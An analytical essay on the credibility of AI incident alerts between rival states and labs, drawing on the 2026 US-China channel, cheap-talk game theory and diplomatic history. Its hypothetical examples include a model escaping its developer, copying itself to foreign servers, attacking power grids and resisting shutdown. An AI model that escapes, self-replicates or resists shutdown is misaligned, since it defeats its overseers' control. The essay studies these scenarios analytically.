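# Credibility and Strategic Misuse of AI Incident Alerts Between Rivals

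## What an AI incident alert says and what a rival can check

An AI incident alert is a notice from one party to another that an AI incident has happened, or that somebody has found an AI hazard, meaning a flaw or capability that could cause an incident later. When the parties are rivals (competing states or AI laboratories), the recipient has trouble knowing whether to believe the alert. It usually cannot inspect the systems described, and the reporter, the party that sends the alert, may gain if the recipient slows its own work, panics or blames somebody else. This problem became practical in September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents.

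### The channel agreed in September 2026

The agreement came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States on 23–25 September. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the two presidents met. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before. The American side proposed alerts at those talks for AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

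The statements the two governments then published are much less detailed. The White House announced the result in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did so in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). China's State Council used the same wording as the ministry. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages. Each government describes the channel in one sentence. The channel is for "SI incidents" in the American version and "AI incidents" in the Chinese version, and both versions drop the qualifier about national security.

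"SI" stands for "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence. The White House says that both sides agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, including in the name of the dialogue that accompanies the channel. Both governments seem to mean the same technology, so the difference may be harmless. But in ordinary technical usage, superintelligence means a system far beyond human ability, and an official who read "SI incident" that way would exclude nearly every accident that current models could cause.

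The larger gaps are in what the channel is for and how it would run. Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what kinds of notice each side would give. Little had changed nearly two months later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

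American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, and a department of the Foreign Ministry led for China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of government in Washington, mainly because of how the American side had staffed it.

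The new dialogue was due to hold its next exchange "by November 2026" according to the American text and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese one. On 10 November Bessent said that the two presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions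 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate dialogue session that was due, or whether anybody settled the channel's thresholds and staffing.

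An outside body that could investigate an alert looks unlikely for now. White House Office of Science and Technology Policy director Michael Kratsios wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not drift toward global governance, Stan reported. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump again opposed global rules for AI in Shenzhen. Just before that meeting, Washington also tightened export limits on advanced AI chips to China, BigGo Finance reported. A Chinese official who receives an American alert will therefore read it as coming from a government openly trying to hold China back, and will have no neutral inspector to ask.

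### A standing dialogue, and telephones that nobody answered

Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren propose a fuller arrangement in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They recommend a standing body that would work out shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying the other side of an incident, and hold consultations and reviews afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic use in it.

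In the proposed structure, a coordinating group would sit above several subgroups that include technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The subgroups would cover both military and non-military matters, though Godek and Elmgren would leave military AI in the physical world to adapted versions of existing defence channels. The definitions and the reviews matter most to whether a rival believes an alert. If the two sides have agreed beforehand what "escaped" or "severe" means, the reporting side has less room to stretch the words. A review some weeks later might also expose a false alert, provided that the reporting side brings evidence to it.

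The two authors want the channels in place before a crisis, and the history of US-China hotlines gives some support for this. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that on the few occasions when Washington had used its hotline to Beijing, the phone had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers. Beijing declined, and China's defence ministry later said that the American action had not created the proper atmosphere for a talk. In that case the line worked and China knew who was calling, but it refused for political reasons that better equipment would not have changed.

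### One alert, six claims

Suppose the new channel works, and one government sends the other this alert: "An autonomous model has escaped and is attacking power-grid software." The alert states or implies at least six claims, and the recipient's ability to check them differs from claim to claim.

| Claim | What the example conveys | What the recipient can check at home |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A model got out of its developer's control, and an attack is under way | The attack, if it touches the recipient's own networks. The escape lies out of sight |
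| Cause | The model is acting by itself | Very little |
| Severity | The electricity supply is at risk | Damage to its own grid, and any large blackout abroad |
| Reach | Left open: one utility, or the grids of several countries | Its own networks only |
| Accident or intent | "Escaped" implies that nobody released the model | Nothing |
| Response | Left open: disconnect, install a fix, hold back from retaliation | Whether a given step would work, and what it would cost |

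The alert describes two events, an escape and an attack. The escape, if it happened, took place inside a data centre that the recipient will never enter. The attack may have left traces on the recipient's side, such as strange commands in a control system's logs or a flaw in the grid software that engineers can find once they know where to look. These traces would be good evidence of an attack, but hardly any evidence of where it came from.

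The cause of an incident is even harder to check. Logs record what an intruder did, but seldom who or what directed it. A model acting by itself, a criminal group using the same model as a tool and a military unit using it under orders could all leave similar traces, and even the reporter may not know which was responsible.

The recipient can check claims about severity and reach mostly within its own territory. It can count the substations that have failed and search its networks for copies of the model, though finding none is weak evidence that there are none if the model is good at hiding. It will hear of a large blackout in the reporter's country from the news, but it can't see whether an intruder has entered a control system there and not yet damaged it. The reporter could therefore freely overstate or understate such intrusions.

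The claim that the escape was an accident matters most politically, but the recipient has the least evidence for judging it, because its truth depends on what people in the other country decided or failed to decide. Suppose the attack has reached the recipient's grid. If the alert is honest, the recipient is the victim of another country's accident. If the reporter released the model on purpose, the same alert is a cover story. An analysis from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that, amid the deep mistrust between major powers, others could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation. An early alert could prevent that misreading, but only if the recipient believes the escape was an accident, which it has no means of testing.

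An alert's recommendations aren't true or false in the way its other claims are, but the recipient can judge them on their merits. If the recipient's own engineers have confirmed a flaw, installing a fix makes sense regardless of who sent the alert or why. The recipient has more reason to be wary of a recommendation to halt its own training because a rival's model escaped, since the reporter would benefit from the halt even if nothing had escaped.

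Everything above concerns what a recipient can do alone, from inside its own borders. If the reporter cooperates, technical methods can let the recipient see somewhat more without opening the reporter's systems to inspection.

### Whose system the alert is about

How much the recipient can check depends heavily on whose system is in question, and small changes to the example bring this out.

"Our model has escaped" is an alert about the reporter's own accident. The reporter holds nearly all the evidence. The admission is embarrassing, which makes it somewhat more credible, but it also lets the reporter give the first account of the event and call it an accident. Bessent seems to have had this sort of alert in mind. EconoTimes reported that he wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models.

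Some alerts concern a shared hazard, such as "The grid software that we both use has a flaw that a model can exploit." The recipient can check this kind of alert much more thoroughly, because it has the same software and can try the exploit on a test machine. But a reporter who gives enough detail for a proper test also teaches the recipient how to carry out the attack, so a careful reporter will be tempted to withhold the details that would make the alert convincing.

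An alert may concern the recipient's own system, as in "Your model has escaped and is attacking our grid." The recipient then holds the best evidence, and its laboratories can check their own records. But it has other reasons to be suspicious. The reporter may have learned of the escape by spying, may be building a case for blame, or may want to see which systems the recipient rushes to inspect. The reporter, in turn, cannot tell whether a denial is honest.

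The published texts use only the general term "AI incidents", which could cover all of these. A recipient should work out which kind of alert it has received before deciding how far to believe it.

### A genuine sender and a true message

Comparisons between the new channel and the Cold War "red telephone" draw attention to whether the line is secure and whether the voice at the other end belongs to the right person. A third party that could forge an alert from Washington to Beijing could do great harm. Engineers have good tools against forgery, including the digital signature, a code that the sender computes from the message with a secret key. Anyone who holds the matching public key can then confirm that the owner of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

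Authentication of this kind establishes who sent the message, but not whether it is true. A genuine sender can lie, and it can also be wrong. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's Emergency Management Agency sent an alert of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. The alert came from the proper authority through the official system, but there was no missile, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

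An AI alert between governments would have a further weakness, because the official who sends it will often be passing on a private laboratory's account of its own accident. The laboratory may have reasons to prefer one account to another. For example, it may find it easier to say that the model acted on its own than to admit that it failed to secure the system. The signature covers only the last step, from one government to the other. Even after confirming who sent the alert, the recipient has only the sender's word. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by making it, it binds nobody, and it cannot be checked.

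### Two ways to be wrong

A recipient deciding on such evidence can err by ignoring a true alert or by acting on a false one. In the grid example, if it ignores a true alert, it might suffer a blackout that a few hours' work would have prevented. If it acts on a false one, it might needlessly cut its control systems off from the network for days, or stop a training run while its rival continues.

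With the same evidence, a recipient cannot fully avoid both acting on false alerts and ignoring true ones. If it demands more proof, it will act on fewer false alerts but ignore more true ones. How much proof it should demand depends on how harmful each error is. Suppose ignoring a true alert would do nine times as much harm as acting on a false one. To minimize its expected loss, the recipient should act if it thinks the alert is more than 10% likely to be true, because at 10% the two expected losses are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). If acting on a false alert were nine times as harmful instead, it should wait until it was more than 90% sure. This gives a liar some advantage, because the worse the hazard it invents, the less sure the recipient needs to be before acting.

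The calculation treats the alert as entirely true or entirely false, which is too simple because a government can believe some of the six claims and reject others. It might rightly believe that its grid is under attack but wrongly reject the claim that the attack is an accident. It would then have acted on a true alert, but might still retaliate against a country that had been trying to warn it.

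## Why an alert that cannot be checked is weak evidence

How far an alert should move a recipient depends on how often the reporter would send the same alert with nothing wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes this exact. The recipient starts from a prior, the probability it gave to the hazard before the alert came. It also needs the chance that the reporter sends an alert when the hazard is real, and the false-alert rate, which is the chance that the reporter sends one in a period when there is no real hazard. The rule then gives the posterior, the probability the recipient should hold after reading the alert:

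posterior = (prior × chance of an alert if the hazard is real) ÷ (overall chance of an alert, true or false)

Suppose a serious hazard arises in 2% of months, and the reporter sends an alert in 90% of those months. Over 10,000 months, a real hazard would arise in 200, and the reporter would send a true alert in 180 of them. The number of false alerts in the other 9,800 months would depend on the reporter.

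| False-alert rate | True alerts | False alerts | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180 | 98 | 180 ÷ 278 = 65% |
| 5% | 180 | 490 | 180 ÷ 670 = 27% |
| 20% | 180 | 1,960 | 180 ÷ 2,140 = 8% |

Nearly three quarters of the alerts from a reporter with a 5% false-alert rate are false, even though it stays quiet in nineteen out of twenty uneventful months. Real hazards are so rare that even a few false alerts outnumber them. A recipient that acts when the probability of a hazard is above 10%, the threshold in the earlier example, should act on an alert from a reporter with a false-alert rate of 1% or 5% and disregard the same alert from a reporter with a rate of 20%. The cutoff is a false-alert rate of about 16.5%.

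A month without an alert is also evidence. With a 5% false-alert rate, it lowers the probability of a hazard from 2% to about 0.2%. Averaged over all months, with and without alerts, the recipient's probability is still exactly 2%. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* states the general rule that a rational agent's expectation of its own posterior equals its prior. So a reporter cannot, on average, make a recipient who knows its reporting habits more alarmed. If it sends more false alerts, each alert raises the recipient's probability by less.

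Engineers can measure how often a smoke detector goes off without a fire, but the recipient of an alert can't look up how often a rival government sends false ones. Some false alerts are honest mistakes, like Hawaii's missile alert. Others are lies, and the government will tell more of them when it benefits from lying. To estimate the false-alert rate, the recipient has to consider how the rival wants it to respond.

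### How much a biased reporter can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of this problem. *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course (Wolitzky, 2024) works through the simplest version of that model, which fits alerts well once the names are changed.

An incident has a severity θ between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The reporter sees θ and sends a message. The recipient, who doesn't see θ, then chooses a response a between 0 (doing nothing) and 1 (the most drastic step available). The recipient's loss is (a − θ)², so it wants its response to match the severity. The reporter's loss is (a − θ − b)², so it wants a response that is higher than the severity by b. Both sides know b, which is the reporter's bias. The message affects the losses only through the recipient's response, and the recipient cannot commit in advance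 to how it will respond.

Exact reports can't be credible here. With a bias of 0.1, a reporter who saw a severity of 0.4 would say 0.5 if the recipient believed the report. If the recipient subtracted 0.1 from every claim, the reporter would add 0.2 instead. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains why talk can still be useful. The argument rules out only precise messages. If the recipient recognizes only a few broad messages, the smallest exaggeration available to the reporter may be larger than it wants.

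Suppose the reporter reveals only which of several intervals contains the severity. The recipient's best response to each message is the midpoint of its interval. At the cutoff between two neighbouring intervals, the reporter must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise it would misreport severities close to the cutoff. The two midpoints must therefore be equally far from the response the reporter wants there, which is the cutoff plus b. It follows that each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4b.

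The rule limits the number of messages. If the lowest of N intervals has length x, the lengths are x, x + 4b, x + 8b and so on, and together they must fill the range from 0 to 1:

Nx + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since x must be positive, the maximum number of distinguishable messages is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

With a bias of 0.1, the expression is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so two are allowed but three are not. With two messages, x is (1 − 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.3. The reporter in effect says "minor" below 0.3 and "severe" above it, and the recipient responds with 0.15 or 0.65. At a severity of exactly 0.3, the reporter wants a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. At a severity of 0.25, it wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, so it truthfully says "minor" even though it would have preferred a somewhat stronger response.

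| Bias b | Most messages | Cutoffs | Share of the recipient's uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | Six, from 0.02 to 0.74 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 100% |

The last column measures uncertainty by variance, the average squared error of the recipient's best guess. As the bias grows, "minor" covers fewer cases and "severe" covers more, until at a bias of 0.25 "severe" covers them all. Even a reporter that sees a severity of zero then wants a response of 0.25, which is equally far from 0 and from 0.5, the recipient's response when it has learned nothing. With any larger bias, that reporter strictly prefers 0.5, so no reporter would choose to say "minor" and the recipient learns nothing from "severe".

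People behave roughly this way in laboratory tests. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found that messages became less informative as the two players' preferences diverged. Farrell and Rabin add that people seem to lie less, and doubt each other less, than game theory suggests. I would not assume the same of rival governments, whose officials draft alerts with lawyers and intelligence staff.

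### Babbling

Economists call messages that have no connection with the truth babbling. Babbling is always an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. If the recipient ignores every alert, the reporter gains nothing by making its alerts depend on the facts, and if the alerts don't depend on the facts, the recipient is right to ignore them. This holds even when the two sides want exactly the same thing.

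Farrell and Rabin think babbling is absurd when two parties share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. People start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. In *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) offer a formal test that often rules babbling out. They ask whether a reporter who saw the lowest severity would be better off if it could prove this. With a bias of 0.1, such a reporter wants a response of 0.1. Babbling fails the test because it gives the reporter 0.5, while proving the truth would give it 0, which is much closer to 0.1. The equilibrium with two messages passes because it gives the reporter 0.15, which is closer still. Under a condition that this example satisfies, only the equilibrium with the most messages survives.

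Babbling is more plausible between Washington and Beijing than it seems in a textbook. The two governments have no public definition of an incident and don't even use the same name for the technology. When nobody answers a hotline, the recipient is also ignoring messages before hearing them, and an official who expects no answer has little reason to prepare a careful alert. Agreed definitions would help even if they didn't reduce the bias.

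### Admissions against interest

The direction of the bias depends on what the alert is about. A reporter tends to overstate a hazard when the recipient would naturally react by slowing down. When a reporter discloses its own accident, it usually wants a milder reaction than the facts call for, because a strong one brings blame and demands for access. The bias is then negative. At −0.1, the cutoff in the example is 0.7 instead of 0.3, so the reporter says "minor" for anything up to 0.7 and "severe" above that.

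The same word from the same government therefore deserves different responses depending on what it describes. When a government reports a hazard that would slow its rival, "severe" means a severity between 0.3 and 1, with an average of 0.65. When it reports its own accident, "severe" means at least 0.7, with an average of 0.85. A government seldom makes up an accident that would embarrass it, so the false-alert rate in Bayes' rule is low for such admissions.

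The bias is harder to determine when an alert concerns a shared hazard. If both sides run the same grid software and the alert recommends a fix, the bias may be close to zero, because a blackout on either side could hurt both. If the alert recommends that everyone stop training large models, and the reporter is behind in the race, the bias is large and positive. A reporter who says "Your model has escaped and is attacking our grid" wants a strong response and may exaggerate to get it, but much of that alert is not cheap talk, because the recipient can check it at home.

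The rule about admissions can fail because a reporter may confess to a small fault to hide a large one. Suppose a laboratory has lost control of a model that copied itself to servers abroad. It expects somebody to notice the odd traffic, so it reports a brief "containment error" that it says its staff have already fixed. The report looks like an admission against interest because it is more embarrassing than silence, but it is less embarrassing than the truth.

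An alert that admits only a small accident can raise the probability that there was a large one, as some invented figures show. Before any alert, the recipient thinks there is a 96% chance that the reporter has had no accident, a 3% chance of a small one and a 1% chance of a large one. It expects the reporter to admit a small accident in 50% of cases where the accident was small and 60% of cases where it was large, and never where there was no accident. The probability of a small accident followed by this alert is then 1.5%, and the probability of a large accident followed by the same alert is 0.6%. Receiving the alert therefore raises the probability of a large accident from 1% to 0.6 ÷ 2.1, or about 29%.

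So an admission is good evidence that the incident is at least as bad as the reporter says, but poor evidence that it is no worse. It also doesn't make the rest of the alert more credible. If a government admits to an escape and then advises its rival to halt all training, the admission is against its interest, but the advice may serve it.

### Whether diplomats can believe each other at all

Political scientists have argued over a similar problem for decades, mostly about threats of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why states sometimes fail to find a settlement that both would prefer to war. He argues that each state has private information about its own strength and resolve, and incentives to misrepresent it. In his model, one state decides how much to take from another, which can accept the loss or fight. If the second state can first announce what it would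 fight for, and loses nothing by doing so, the first state makes the same demand whatever it hears (leaving aside cases where it picks its demand at random), because strong and weak states alike would make any announcement that reduced the demand.

The July crisis of 1914 is Fearon's main illustration. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. German leaders gave such statements little weight. Their own secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier, and they knew that Russia had reason to sound resolute whether or not it was. The warning was true, but it failed as an alert because a bluffing Russia would have sent the same one.

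Fearon's other case, Japan before its war with Russia in 1904, is closer to the problem of technical secrets. Russian leaders were confident of winning, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan knew more about its own army and had better intelligence on Russian forces, but it couldn't correct the Russian view by announcing that its army was good. Explaining how it planned to win might have convinced the Russians, but it would also have made the plan less likely to work. A laboratory that could prove a hazard only by showing what its best model can do faces the same choice.

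Robert Trager (2010) disputes the conclusion that private talk is empty in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*. He starts from an exchange in the autumn of 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would go against its interests. The reply was private and noncommittal, and Germany gave up nothing and risked little of its reputation by sending it. Yet Russia believed it, and a Russian diplomat later gave it as the reason for dropping the idea of a war on Austria.

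Trager argues that the reply was dangerous to send because Russia might believe it. If Russia came to see Germany as an obstacle, it could turn to France, Germany's enemy. A German government that cared little about Austria would not have run that risk, so sending the reply was evidence that Germany did care. Trager's model gives the threatened state more choices than Fearon's does. Besides giving way or standing firm, it can arm, find allies or strike first. These responses hurt the threatening state even if it later backs down, so a state that would only be bluffing may prefer not to make the threat.

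Ramsay (2011), in *Cheap talk diplomacy, voluntary negotiations, and variable bargaining power*, shows that talk can coordinate states, reveal information and change the chance of war when the states can choose afterward whether to fight or bargain, and the bargaining could settle in more than one way. But Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, studied countries that arm out of fear of each other and found that in many situations talking beforehand does not enable them to cooperate. Fearon also allows that a state can build a reputation if similar situations recur often enough.

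The two sides of this debate conflict less than they seem to over AI alerts, because their results apply to different kinds of alert. Fearon's result applies when a liar and an honest reporter want the same reaction. An alert such as "This training method is dangerous, so stop using it" fits this case, since both want the rival to stop. Trager's result applies when being believed would hurt a liar. If a government reports that its own model has escaped, its rival may block network traffic from that government's territory, put cyber forces on alert or speed up its own programme. Hardly any government would risk those responses by inventing an escape, though one trying to disguise an attack might.

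Trager's model also shows that war can occur because resolved states choose not to reveal their resolve, even when they could and doing so would prevent the war. They fear that the other side would use the warning to prepare. An AI developer's government could reason similarly about a true alert. Admitting that a model broke out of a secure facility also reveals that the model is capable of doing so, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to AI, argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state reaches superintelligence. A leading state that feared such a war might keep quiet about its accidents, so its rival should be less reassured by silence than the Bayesian calculation suggested.

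Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) gives a reason to doubt that a neutral mediator would solve the problem of belief. A mediator who wants only to prevent conflict has an incentive to tell each side that the other will fight, whether or not this is true, because that makes both more willing to concede. Advice to concede is more credible from a mediator who favours the side receiving it. By the same reasoning, an international safety body that cares only about avoiding disaster has an incentive to overstate danger, which is a positive bias in the Crawford-Sobel sense. Beijing might therefore find an alarming account of an American hazard more credible if it came from a friendly government that would lose if China delayed.

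### One alert, two audiences

A rival is rarely the only party that reacts to an alert, since a government's citizens and a laboratory's investors may also hear of it. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, studied how a second audience affects a speaker's honesty. In their model there are two possible states of the world, and each of two audiences picks one of two actions. The speaker gains or loses something when an audience learns the truth instead of believing the opposite. It will be honest with one audience in private only if honesty does not leave it worse off in either state. When it addresses both audiences in public, it can lose from one audience's response and still be honest, as long as its combined gains and losses do not leave it worse off in either state.

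Consider a laboratory that has studied a hazard in a training method that its rival also uses. It would like the rival to think the hazard grave, and its own investors to think it slight. With made-up payoffs:

| True state | Gain if the rival learns the truth | Gain if investors learn the truth | Total in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave hazard | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Slight hazard | −2 | +3 | +1 |

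In private, the laboratory would exaggerate the hazard to the rival and play it down to investors, so neither should believe it. In public, these two incentives cancel, and the laboratory does better by being honest in both states. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Sometimes a speaker would be honest with one audience in private but is honest with the other only when both are listening, which they call one-sided discipline.

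A second audience can also spoil a conversation that would have been honest in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and they suggest that if all statements at summit meetings were public, little might remain but "vacuous posturing". Two governments might be frank with each other about a flaw in software that both use, but not if they were overheard by voters who would blame them for it. Each government has published a single sentence about the September channel, which leaves open whether alerts will stay secret. Each choice has advantages. Publicity helps most when the reporter's two audiences would reward opposite lies, and does not help at all when both would reward the same lie.

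An alert could also be partly public, for example with a short public notice that an incident has happened and a technical account sent privately through the channel. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extends the Crawford-Sobel model to more than one recipient and finds that combining public and private messages can convey more than either alone. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov) reports clear evidence from a laboratory experiment that adding an audience changes communication between a speaker and the first listener. Farrell and Gibbons leave open what a recipient should infer when someone says in private what they could have said in public.

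### Where AI incidents depart from the model

The Crawford-Sobel limit of 0.25 depends on assumptions that often fail in AI incidents, though the failure does not always hurt the recipient. Most obviously, the model assumes that both sides know the reporter's bias, but a recipient may not know whether a rival wants it to panic or to relax. If the recipient thinks biases of +0.3 and −0.3 are equally likely, two messages can convey information, even though either bias would rule out communication if it were known. A reporter who wants a stronger response says "severe" when severity is above 0.2, and one who wants a weaker response says it only above 0.8. The recipient's best responses are then 0.66 to "severe" and 0.34 to "minor". It learns something because each message might have come from a reporter who was reluctant to send it. Rivals seldom think the two biases equally likely, though.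 A Chinese official who reads an American alert in the week of new chip controls will assume that the Americans want China to slow down.

An alert about an escaped model makes claims about cause, reach and intent as well as severity, and the reporter's bias may differ from one claim to the next. Having more than one thing to report on can make some statements credible. Wolitzky describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The buyer has no reason to believe praise of either good, but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller earns the same from both. In the example, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a reporter who only wants to keep its rival busy has no reason to lie about which of two software flaws is worse, so a recipient could ask for a ranking when it would not trust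 a rating. Wolitzky doubts how robust such results are, because even a slight preference could determine what the speaker says. For example, a reporter whose spies had been using one of the flaws would probably say the other was worse.

Real alerts start conversations, but the basic model allows only one message. In an example by Krishna and Morgan that Wolitzky works through, a reporter with a bias of 0.1 first says whether the severity is above or below 0.2. If it is above, talks continue with probability 5/9, and if they do, the reporter says whether it is above or below 0.4. If talks break off, the recipient must respond knowing only that the severity is above 0.2. This risk makes a reporter with a mild incident more willing to say so at once. The gain is small here, with 36% of the recipient's uncertainty remaining, compared with 37% after a single message. It matters more at higher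 biases. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) shows that longer exchanges improve on a single message for biases from 0.125 to about 0.35, well above the level at which a single message stops conveying anything.

Real incidents depart from the model in other ways that make the problem worse. The model's reporter knows the severity exactly, but a laboratory in the first hours of an incident is often guessing, and the government that passes on its account may add its own bias. The recipient therefore cannot tell an exaggeration from a mistake. The model also assumes that all severities are equally likely, but most incidents are minor. A recipient that has learned to ignore alerts will therefore do almost nothing when an alert about a grave incident arrives, instead of choosing the middling response of 0.5. Finally, the model's squared losses count overreaction and underreaction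 as equally bad, although one may be worse than the other if it causes a blackout.

Finally, the model assumes that lying carries no penalty and that claims cannot be proven. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk as one extreme of a range. The other extreme is verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. An alert between rivals usually falls between the two, because the recipient can test a few of the claims itself and the reporter may face consequences later if a lie is discovered.

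## Exaggerated hazards as a way to slow a competitor

The Crawford-Sobel model takes the reporter's bias as given. Between competitors, much of that bias comes from the value of delaying a rival. A laboratory finds a hazard, or makes one up, and sends an alert. The rival, or a regulator with power over it, halts a training run or a release while someone investigates. The reporter keeps working during the halt, so it narrows the rival's lead or extends its own.

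### What a pause is worth

Suppose two laboratories are working towards the same milestone at the same speed, and measure the distance between them in months of work. Then:

reporter's new lead = old lead + months the recipient pauses − months the reporter pauses

A reporter that is behind has a negative lead.

| Reporter's position before | Recipient pauses | Reporter pauses | Reporter's position after |
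|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months ahead | 3 months | 0 | 7 months ahead |
| 4 months behind | 3 months | 0 | 1 month behind |
| 4 months behind | 6 months | 0 | 2 months ahead |
| 4 months behind | 6 months | 2 months | Level |
| 4 months behind | 6 months | 6 months | 4 months behind |

A leader and a follower gain the same number of months from a rival's pause, but those months are worth more to a follower that can use them to overtake. The leader would probably have finished first anyway, so a longer lead mostly protects it against surprises. A laboratory that is slightly behind therefore has the strongest incentive to exaggerate hazards. The leader's alerts deserve to be taken somewhat more seriously for this reason, and also because the leader tends to encounter new hazards first.

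Matched pauses are an obvious remedy, but they can still narrow the gap between laboratories if the follower keeps learning from the leader's published models while its own training is stopped. If it learns at half its usual speed, a six-month joint pause shrinks a four-month gap to one month. A third laboratory that keeps working gains six months on the leader.

A false alert can benefit the sender even if the rival probably won't believe it. If the alert has a 10% chance of causing a six-month pause, and otherwise the rival suspends work for two weeks while it checks, the expected delay is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.05 months. Nearly half of that comes from cases where the rival checks the alert and rejects it. The cheap-talk model omits this effect because it assumes that the rival's response depends only on what it believes and that checking takes no time.

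Economists call this conduct "raising rivals' costs". *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares it with predatory pricing, where a company sells at a loss to drive others out of the market. A company that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, without first losing money, even if they all stay in business. It may also spend very little. The paper's example is a mandatory product standard that shuts out rivals but costs the company that wanted it almost nothing.

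The strategy can pay even when the new rule binds the company that asked for it. Salop and Scheffman consider a dominant firm with many small rivals. The firm gains if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. With the firm's output held fixed, their model gives:

price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + d ÷ ((1 − m) × s))

Here m is the dominant firm's market share, d is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and s is the percentage by which the small rivals increase their output in response to the same rise. Suppose a safety test adds $3 to the rivals' cost per unit and $1 to the dominant firm's. If m and d are both 0.5 and s is 1, the price rises by $1.50, so the dominant firm earns 50 cents more per unit even after paying for the test. A laboratory therefore doesn't show good faith merely by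 offering to obey the rule it proposes. The recipient would have to know what the rule costs each side.

### Exaggerating without inventing anything

Exaggerating a real finding is safer for a reporter than inventing a hazard, because a reporter that invents one has no evidence to offer when the rival asks for it.

The simplest way to slow a rival with an incident alert is to overstate the incident's severity. Suppose a model wrote a working exploit for a test server that engineers had deliberately weakened. The reporter could say that the model "can attack critical infrastructure". The rival could not disprove this from the logs, because the exploit is real and the test did not show that the model would fail against a better-defended target.

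A reporter can also describe a local fault as one that affects every similar model. The real cause might be a bad batch of training data or a misconfigured monitoring tool. Neither would concern the rival, but a warning that "models trained by this method resist shutdown" would. Such claims are sometimes correct, because laboratories use similar methods. The rival can test its own models, but this takes time, and a clean result might only mean that the fault is rare.

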